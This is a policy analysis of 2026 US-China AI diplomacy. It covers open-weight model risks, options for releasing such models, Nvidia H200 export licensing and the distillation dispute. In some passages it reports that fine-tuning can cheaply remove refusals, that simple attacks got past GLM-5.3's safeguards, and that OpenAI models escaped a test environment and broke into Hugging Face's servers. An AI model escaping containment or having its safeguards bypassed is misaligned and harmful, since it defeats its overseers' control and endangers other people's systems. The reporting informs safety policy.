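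By this reasoning, misuse by non-state actors and the physical security of biological laboratories are good places to start. Loss of control comes next, because the danger does not come from the rival country, although a company may be reluctant to report an embarrassing accident. For military AI, simple rules and urgent messages are suitable, at least at first. Cyberattacks, the best-documented danger of 2026, are awkward because both countries want to stop criminals from carrying them out but also carry them out themselves.

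Non-state actors are an easy subject for the talks, but not necessarily the most important one. A protocol that covered only them would leave out some of the most capable attackers, because a government has more money, better hackers and often better access to models than a criminal gang. It could still reduce a real danger, and officials who had already exchanged reliable warnings about crime might find it easier to discuss a military accident later. The labour market, the last item on Reuters' list in July, involves few secrets, but neither government needs the other's permission to help people who lose their jobs.

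## Can the two countries limit the risks of openly released models?

They can limit some of the risks, but mostly before a model's release. Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but anyone, including a criminal gang, can download an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are also Chinese. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. A protocol would have to cover open-weight models to address the easiest way of getting a powerful one, and that would require more of China than of the United States.

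### Why control has to come before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban customers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to remove the refusals. A joint report by the House committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of this at a few thousand dollars of computing.

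Copies also spread quickly. The page for Z.ai's next model, *GLM-5.3*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in one month. It listed three versions that users had trained further and 37 that they had compressed to run on smaller machines. Even if Z.ai took down its page, it could not delete the copies on other people's computers. Any flaw in the original spreads with those copies, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as a risk alongside deliberate misuse.

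Attackers already use open models. The House report cites public accounts of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Neither case shows that the attackers needed an open model.

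### The case for openness

Open models are relatively cheap. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Users can also adapt open models to their needs and run them on their own machines without sending data to the developer. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

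Openness also makes users less dependent on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Customers could have kept running an open model they had already downloaded.

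In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had caused leading American models to refuse to help. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) contrasted the break-in with the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, five days before the disclosure. The break-in is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe, but OpenAI could still change or withdraw its models afterwards, which a developer cannot do with copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

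R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an open release can narrow the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced users while raising the total dangerous capability. Withholding a model would thus slow a small gang more than a foreign intelligence service, but it would also slow a small company trying to defend itself.

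### What happened with GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai had trained it to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54% in Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real weaknesses in the software Chrome uses to run web pages. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%, and the best American model scored 78%.

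During the delay, selected security partners could test the model in controlled settings. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run on the host's servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

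Outside testers confirmed Z.ai's concern about GLM-5.3's abilities but not its confidence in the safeguards. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done in April. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but CAISI's assessment supports their view of the model's abilities.

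These findings weaken a reassuring argument from the summer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* had suggested that open models might be less dangerous than feared, because Kimi K3 had not achieved the most serious kind of exploit on any ExploitBench task. In July, AISI found that the best open models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, but warned that this did not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's recent jump. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 matched it within about five months.

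### Four ways to handle such a model

The two governments could agree on shared tests, a threshold above which developers would withhold a model's weights, staged releases, or duties for the services that host models. These measures would burden some parties more than others.

| Option | Who would act | Main cost to the US | Main cost to China | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests before release | Developers and government testers | Showing China how American testers work | Letting foreign officials examine unreleased products | A model comes out with no test record, or scores much higher afterwards |
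| Capability threshold | Governments set it; developers withhold weights above it | Limits on American open models | Losing its best open models as a way to win foreign users | Anyone can test the published weights, but nobody can recall them |
| Staged release | Developers give defenders early access | Small, since its leading companies already restrict their best cyber models | Slower release and lost publicity | The weights appear before the agreed date |
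| Duties on hosting services | Model platforms, cloud companies and sellers of access | Compliance costs for American hosts | Policing its own hosts and accepting removals abroad | Inspectors find banned copies or open accounts without checks |

#### Shared tests

American and British testers have already examined a Chinese model before its weights came out. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). On 23 July, Britain's AISI and the US agency CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their usual tests because of the way the model was hosted, and they name no Chinese agency as a partner.

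If such an arrangement with China had existed in August, Z.ai would have given both CAISI and a Chinese testing body access during the two-week delay. Defenders would have had the official assessment before the release instead of about three weeks after the planned date. Z.ai could still have published the weights whatever the result, because a testing requirement alone does not prevent publication.

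The testers would also need to know that the published model was the one they had tested. If they had the weights, they could compute a digital fingerprint of the files (a short code that changes if anyone alters them) and compare it with the fingerprint of the public version. If they had only used the model over the internet, they would have to repeat the tests after release and look for large differences.

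A less demanding version would not give foreign officials access to unreleased models. The two governments could agree on testing methods and each test its own companies' models, which is close to what Singer proposed. Each would have to trust the other's results until the weights were released. It is also unclear who would do the testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that no single American institution clearly owns model evaluation or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem with a different structure.

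#### A threshold for withholding weights

A risk threshold would block the release of some models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even if users modify the model, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or delays access. The red zone begins when a model crosses a danger threshold in a field such as cyberattacks. The developer then suspends the release and has the model evaluated again.

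Whether a limit on open release would block a particular model depends partly on the test used to set it. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, whereas the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average. A rule based on full control in ExploitBench would therefore have let Moonshot publish the weights. But Kimi K3 also took over The Last Ones, AISI's small simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, so a rule based on a single successful network takeover would have blocked publication.

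Test results also depend on chance. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, a test with ten attempts would clear it about 35% of the time, because that is the probability of ten failures in a row (0.9¹⁰). The two governments would have to agree on how many attempts to run and what to do when a result is close to the threshold.

If the threshold for withholding a model had been 50% on ExploitBench, Z.ai would have had to keep GLM-5.3's weights on its own servers. That would have served Bessent's aim better than a two-week delay, but only until another developer published an equally capable model. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within about six weeks of each other, so a promise from one company could lose its value quickly. The threshold would have to bind every leading developer in both countries, and preferably in others.

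A rule limiting open releases would hurt China most, since its companies compete largely by publishing weights. American companies that sell access to closed models would gain from the removal of their cheapest rivals, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt the motives behind the rule. The rule could still affect American companies that release open models. When OpenAI prepared its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

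#### Staged release

Z.ai used this option by itself. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, Fasano and colleagues reported. However, they had months, while Z.ai's partners had two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models, and this restriction has no fixed end date.

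The two governments could easily check whether companies kept to an agreed minimum delay. But a gang could download GLM-5.3 on the first day after the delay. The agreement would be stronger if the delay ended only when a model passed a test, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends for release decisions in general. Anthropic's results suggest that Z.ai could not have published GLM-5.3 on schedule if the test had required safeguards to withstand simple attacks. Z.ai might never have been able to publish it, because users can remove safeguards from any open model with today's methods.

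#### Duties on hosting services

Hosts matter because the largest open models need expensive computers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each, its weights alone need about 750 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary computers don't have that much, so many users will rent machines or buy access from a company that runs the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests identity checks, rate limits and monitoring for such companies.

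After GLM-5.3 crossed the line, a cloud company could watch for customers using it in attacks, and Hugging Face could check who was downloading it and remove versions without safeguards. The United States could require much of this without China's agreement. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that China blocks Hugging Face, but that models from Chinese companies make up 41% of downloads there. Beijing would still have to impose similar duties on Chinese platforms, or users would switch to them. Even then, nobody could monitor a gang that ran a compressed copy of the model on its own chips.

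An agreed delay with early access for defenders would be the easiest of these measures to adopt, because Z.ai has already tried it and anyone can see when the weights are released. Only a threshold would keep a dangerous model from non-state actors for longer, but it would require the largest concession from China. Duties on hosts would be most useful for models that are already public.

### Who wants open models on the agenda?

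Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, who both work on AI governance, made the main proposal in The Wire China in June 2026. They wanted a working group of technical and policy experts to meet regularly, exchange concerns and practices, and perhaps move on to shared standards for high-risk open models. Later, the group could discuss limits for closed models. They argued that open models are a suitable subject for two countries that distrust each other, because researchers anywhere can inspect published weights and check whether a model meets a standard. They also thought both governments value open models and have reason to fear the public reaction to a disaster.

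The point about checking is sound, and it distinguishes open models from most military AI. But inspection after publication finds a breach only when it is too late to undo the release. Inspection would deter a company that feared punishment at home or the loss of foreign customers, so an agreement would also need penalties, which each government would have to impose on its own companies.

Xiao took a similar view in September, suggesting that the two sides could move closer on testing before deployment and on responsible release practices. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander gave the opposite advice in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices that excluded open-source policy and export controls. Their plan would allow the two sides to share methods for testing open models, but not to set a joint threshold for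 publishing them. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong's warning against using security as a pretext for restrictions also covered open-source models.

Neither government is known to have put joint rules for open models on the agenda. The closest evidence is the American press report before the summit that listed misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors among the planned topics. Neither side confirmed the report. In September, Xiao wrote that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue.

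### How China's policy changed in 2025 and 2026

The Chinese government has promoted open models for years. They help companies across the economy adopt AI and, as Loke and Casper noted, lessen the effect of American chip controls. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report.

Chinese regulators have paid more attention to the risks since 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration urged developers of open models to do more to assess security flaws. A leading think tank with government ties tested 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. Neither step set a level of ability above which developers had to withhold weights.

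*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the limits on overseas access Beijing was considering in the summer of 2026 could include open-weight models. Such a limit would work only if companies stopped publishing the weights openly, since people abroad can obtain any file that is free to download in China. The effect could resemble a safety threshold, but if Beijing's aim was to keep valuable technology at home, it would choose which models to restrict by their commercial or strategic value rather than their danger to others.

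Some Chinese companies were also tightening their licences. The House report describes new terms that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Criminals can ignore a licence, so these terms protect the developer's income more than the public.

### The House chairmen's report on American use of Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They concluded that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. American companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed models, and no American open model could match them on price and performance.

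The chairmen used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as case studies. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and its AI assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer for their models. Bot Mutiny found no allegation in the parts it reviewed that any of the three companies had broken the law.

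The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is partly right, because a company that builds its products around a model may find it costly to switch. The chairmen also pointed out that an altered and renamed copy of a model is harder to trace than a piece of equipment. But a model on an American company's own servers keeps working without its Chinese developer, which cannot switch it off. The greater risk is that the company will depend on the developer for future versions. The chairmen also warned that the models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary tests miss.

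Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, lists of the AI components in a product, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban could protect this work and infrastructure from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a model to attack them. American open models would give companies a domestic alternative, but they would also need limits if they became as capable as GLM-5.3.

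The Trump administration had already considered similar measures. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and in July 2026 officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Z.ai is on the Entity List, but GLM-5.3 still spread. In August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models despite protests from Nvidia and other companies, and plans for a body to supervise model releases had reportedly stalled, according to Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026). In September The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

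By November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder idea, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Companies such as Airbnb would have to say on their websites that they used Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The Treasury, which was leading the AI talks with China, was thus considering a unilateral rule to reduce American use of Chinese open models. The rule would not affect what Chinese developers published or who could download it.

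## What part did Nvidia's chips and the visiting executives play?

Nvidia's H200 chip drew more attention at the summit than the AI talks did, but there is no public evidence that either government traded one for the other. The US government had already approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of these chips to Chinese companies, and the Chinese government was discouraging those companies from buying them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, travelled with Trump, but accounts of the trip describe him at ceremonies, not in negotiations.

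### The H200

The H200 is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* ranked it second only to the B200, a Blackwell chip. The H200 is much more capable than the H20, which Washington cleared for sale in China about six months before it cleared the H200.

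Chinese chipmakers had still not matched the H200 by November 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The gap seems to be widest in training. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. Chinese chips already made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University.

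Prices on China's unofficial market give a rough idea of what the chips were worth to buyers. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier, and one with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million, one person told Reuters. The price gap probably overstates the difference in performance, because Blackwell buyers also pay for the risk of getting around a complete ban.

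### From a ban to licensed sales

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules later. The H200 was among the barred chips. The policy changed after Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025. In December, Trump's administration said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Reuters noted in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that the decision to allow sales followed months of lobbying by Huang.

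The rule came with conditions, which The Next Web and Reuters described:

- Nvidia may sell China no more than half as many H200s as it sells in the United States, and must certify that it has enough stock there.
- An independent American laboratory must check each shipment.
- Buyers must show that they have adequate security and certify that they will not use the chips for military purposes.
- The US government receives 25% of the revenue.

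Because of the last condition, the chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes, have to enter the United States before going to China. American law does not let the government charge a fee on exports, so it collects its share as an import tariff. Officials in Beijing feared that someone could tamper with the chips on the way.

The US administration argued that H200 sales to China would keep Chinese chip designers from catching up, because Chinese companies would buy from Nvidia instead. Huang added that the H200 was a generation old and that the sales would support American jobs. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations replied that more chips for China meant fewer for American firms and "a smaller US lead in AI over China". The limit on volume only partly addresses his objection, because every H200 that reaches China adds to the computing power available there. Both arguments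 depend on Chinese companies receiving the chips, and by the time of the summit they had received none.

### Approved but not delivered

On 14 May, the day of the formal talks, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy H200s. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, either from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, according to the report, which Aaj TV carried as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

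More exact figures came out six months later, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications by 11 May. This was about a quarter of the number sellers had requested. The total includes the MI325X, a roughly comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD.

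Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The ban on military use depended heavily on promises from these companies, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

American officials blamed Beijing for the lack of deliveries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that China's government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry. Scholars at Fudan University objected that such remarks glossed over the American licensing conditions and security reviews.

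The evidence mostly supports Lutnick. By January Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, but customs officials were telling agents that the chips could not enter the country. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Beijing then told companies to pause their orders, while the State Council promoted a review of supply chains to reduce dependence on American chips. The American conditions also mattered, because routing the chips through the United States gave Beijing a security reason to refuse them.

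### What officials said about chips at the summit

On 14 May US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion", while Bessent spoke of "back-and-forth" on them. On the way home, Trump first denied that the H200 had come up, then said it had. He said China had not approved purchases because "they want to develop their own", but added that "something could happen on that". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that its position on American chip controls was well known.

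These accounts are compatible if the two sides mentioned chips briefly and settled nothing. Greer did not deny that the subject had come up, and Trump's second answer fits Bessent's remark. According to Geopolitechs, Trump also said he would discuss the H200 with Huang and the computer executive Michael Dell the following Monday, so he evidently regarded the question as open.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less flexible. He acknowledged to NBC News that Trump had allowed sales of certain chips, but said it would be "dumb" to sell America's most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and move ahead. His position was consistent with the existing policy of allowing sales of the H200 but not Blackwell.

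### Huang and the other executives

Before the trip, the White House published a list of 16 business leaders who would accompany Trump. Huang was not on it. He boarded the president's plane on 13 May, when it stopped in Alaska to refuel. A source told Reuters that Trump had invited him. Unnamed Nvidia sources told the Chinese financial outlet Caixin that the company had made the arrangements two days earlier, although it looked like a last-minute decision.

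Some observers took Huang's late arrival as a subtle signal from Washington to Beijing, and Reuters wrote that it had raised hopes of a breakthrough on the H200. In Beijing he attended the welcoming ceremony and the state banquet. He told the state broadcaster CCTV that he hoped the two presidents would build on their good relationship.

Geopolitechs reported that during one meeting Trump asked the executives, apparently without having planned it, to introduce themselves to Xi one by one. Trump called them the best representatives of American business and said he encouraged them to expand their work with China. Xi reportedly told him afterwards that the introductions had been a very good idea.

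None of these accounts describes Huang or another executive negotiating with Chinese officials or helping to bring about the AI talks. Trump and Huang may well have discussed the H200 during their many hours together on the plane, but no account of such a conversation has come out. Huang's influence is easier to see in the lobbying before January. If he went to Beijing to get H200s delivered, he had little success, since no large deliveries followed the trip.

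### Chip sales after the summit

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips had begun but that there had been "very few". The US government was still approving new buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

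The figures that officials and news reports gave during the year measure different things.

| What the figure counts | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| H200s that Chinese companies had ordered | More than 2 million | January 2026 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips in the licence applications | More than 3.4 million | To May 2026 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved | 879,868 | 11 May 2026 |
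| H200s delivered | None | 14 May 2026 |
| H200s that Beijing might allow in | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |

Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November. Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending 25 October. A year earlier, an eight-chip server had cost about 2 million yuan on the unofficial market, or roughly $35,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, which fits the reports of 10,000 per company. If the sales had included all of the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of that stock as sold, or the estimate was too high.

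On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and left them out of its forecast. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Three days later Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". He attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

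Bessent was right about Beijing's aim, but Chinese companies wanted the H200. They had ordered two million before their government intervened, and buyers on the unofficial market were paying about three times the previous year's price. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, which American rules allow. The Chinese government was holding back large imports of the H200.

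### Huang's departure and the rule on remote access

Huang, the industry's most prominent advocate of chip sales to China, resigned on 12 November. The New York Times had reported that he had an affair with a businesswoman whom American intelligence suspects of being a Chinese spy. Beijing denies the allegation (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). The businesswoman used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

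Within days the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot import a Blackwell chip may still be able to rent one over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify who is using their chips. Sales of chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences.

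The rule came soon after the scandal, but Congress had been concerned about remote access since at least the previous year, when a congressman introduced a bill to restrict it. It is unclear whether Huang's departure was related to Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200. Bessent said the spying allegations had not come up when Trump met Xi in November.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The administration has called all AI "super intelligence" since September.) In May, Bessent had said that chip sales were a matter for the Commerce Department. By November, he had publicly accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips from China, and the Treasury, which was leading the AI talks, was helping to write chip policy.

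### Were chips traded for AI talks?

No public text or official's statement makes one part of a trade depend on the other, and no participant's account of the bargaining is public. The case for a trade therefore depends on timing and on what each side stood to gain. A change in chip policy soon after the summit, with no other obvious cause, would strengthen it.

The timing is evidence against a trade of chip sales for AI talks. Washington opened the way for H200 sales in December 2025, five months before the summit, and the approvals in the House committee's records began that month, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The first public report of possible AI talks appeared on 6 May. Washington may still have meant some approvals to please Beijing before Trump arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia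 H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But he could have been responding to Nvidia's lobbying, and even if the approvals were a gesture to Beijing, they could have served many purposes besides AI talks.

It is also hard to see what China would have gained. Beijing was keeping most H200s out of the country, so permission to buy them would have been a poor reward for agreeing to talk. Blackwell chips would have been worth more, but Washington did not release them, and in November it also restricted remote access to them.

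There is better evidence that Washington used export controls as a bargaining tool in its wider relations with China. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning the controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". He pointed out that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to its export control list since October 2025, the longest such pause in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding back more than 100 additions, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Meeks is an opponent of the president, but the pause he described is real and began around the time of the trade truce.

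The pause may have made Beijing more willing to discuss AI, because officials from the trade negotiations also prepared the AI talks. However, the pause began more than six months before the AI agreement, and the truce alone can explain it. China's restrictions on rare earths, which Western manufacturers need for magnets and motors, gave Washington a much stronger reason to avoid a new dispute over exports than a promise of talks did.

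The two governments could still make a trade over chips later. China sought relief from chip controls at the Geneva talks of 2024, and Washington refused to exchange it for promises on AI safety. Two years later, scholars at Fudan University called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. If many Chinese officials share that view, they will probably raise chips again, whatever the United States puts on the agenda.

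## Where do American and Chinese aims differ?

The United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI, while China wants to catch up and have an equal say in the rules. Their aims are closer on preventing misuse by criminals and keeping people in control of AI systems. Apart from chips, their biggest AI dispute of 2026 was over distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Washington treats distillation as a threat to both the American lead and safety.

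### American priorities

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for removing regulations, building AI infrastructure and making more chips at home, according to its summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The plan's security assessments and measures against biological threats could help keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. But the plan also supports open-source AI, and non-state actors can download open models.

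Trump has talked mostly about winning. Asia Times reported that on 23 July 2026, while confirming that he would discuss AI with Xi again, he said "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". In June he had signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect American models from Chinese distillation. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, the memorandum also bars companies from disabling or changing an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government approves.

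### Chinese priorities

China presented its own programme at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In the official text of his opening speech, Xi (2026) asked how to achieve "AI for all when the divide keeps widening". In the speech's title, he called for a "just and equitable" system of global governance.

The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the organization would be an independent intergovernmental body and uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", the same words the Chinese delegation used in Geneva in 2024.

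Twelve of the founders are Asian countries and ten are African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), which also lists Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus. These make up 28 of the 29 founders, so at most one is from Western Europe. The organisation gives China a group of partners, many of them poorer countries, and a base on its own territory. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but the organisation is separate from the UN, which China says should be the main channel for governing AI. If the organisation wrote its own rules, China would have to explain how they fitted with the UN's.

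Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the Shanghai conference. The timing counts against the conference as a reason, because Bessent had announced the talks two months before it.

China also wants access to technology. In September, its commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said it was willing to hold professional discussions on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. But Beijing was holding back imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, so it evidently wants access without making its industry dependent on American suppliers. It also guards technology with Chinese origins. The Star reported that by May,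 Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

China wants to use AI widely as well as safely. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of its central bank, said in June that China's greatest advantage was its many factories and industries, and had never been about building the largest model. That strategy requires plenty of cheap, adequate models, which helps explain why distillation appeals to China.

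### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

The phrase the two presidents adopted for their relationship, "strategic stability", hides some of these differences. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu compared how the two governments explained it after the summit. In Washington, it often means reducing the risk of conflict between rivals. The White House used the phrase alongside a list of purchases and new trade bodies, and Liu concluded that the White House wanted competition calm enough to bring economic and political benefits.

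Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the phrase more political content. He linked it to respect for China's "core interests", its system and path of development, and three joint communiqués that the two governments issued between 1972 and 1982, all of which partly concern Taiwan. In Liu's reading, Beijing also expects the United States to stop defining the relationship mainly as competition.

The difference matters for AI because many American measures fit the first meaning but not the second. Washington can tighten chip controls and still consider the relationship stable as long as the two sides keep talking and avoid a crisis, while Beijing can call the same controls an attack on China's development and therefore a breach of stability. Neither government has applied the phrase to a particular AI dispute in this way, but the distillation dispute would be an obvious candidate.

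### The distillation dispute

#### From company complaints to a White House accusation

The first accusations concerned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model unsettled American markets in 2025. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation in a letter to Congress in February 2026.

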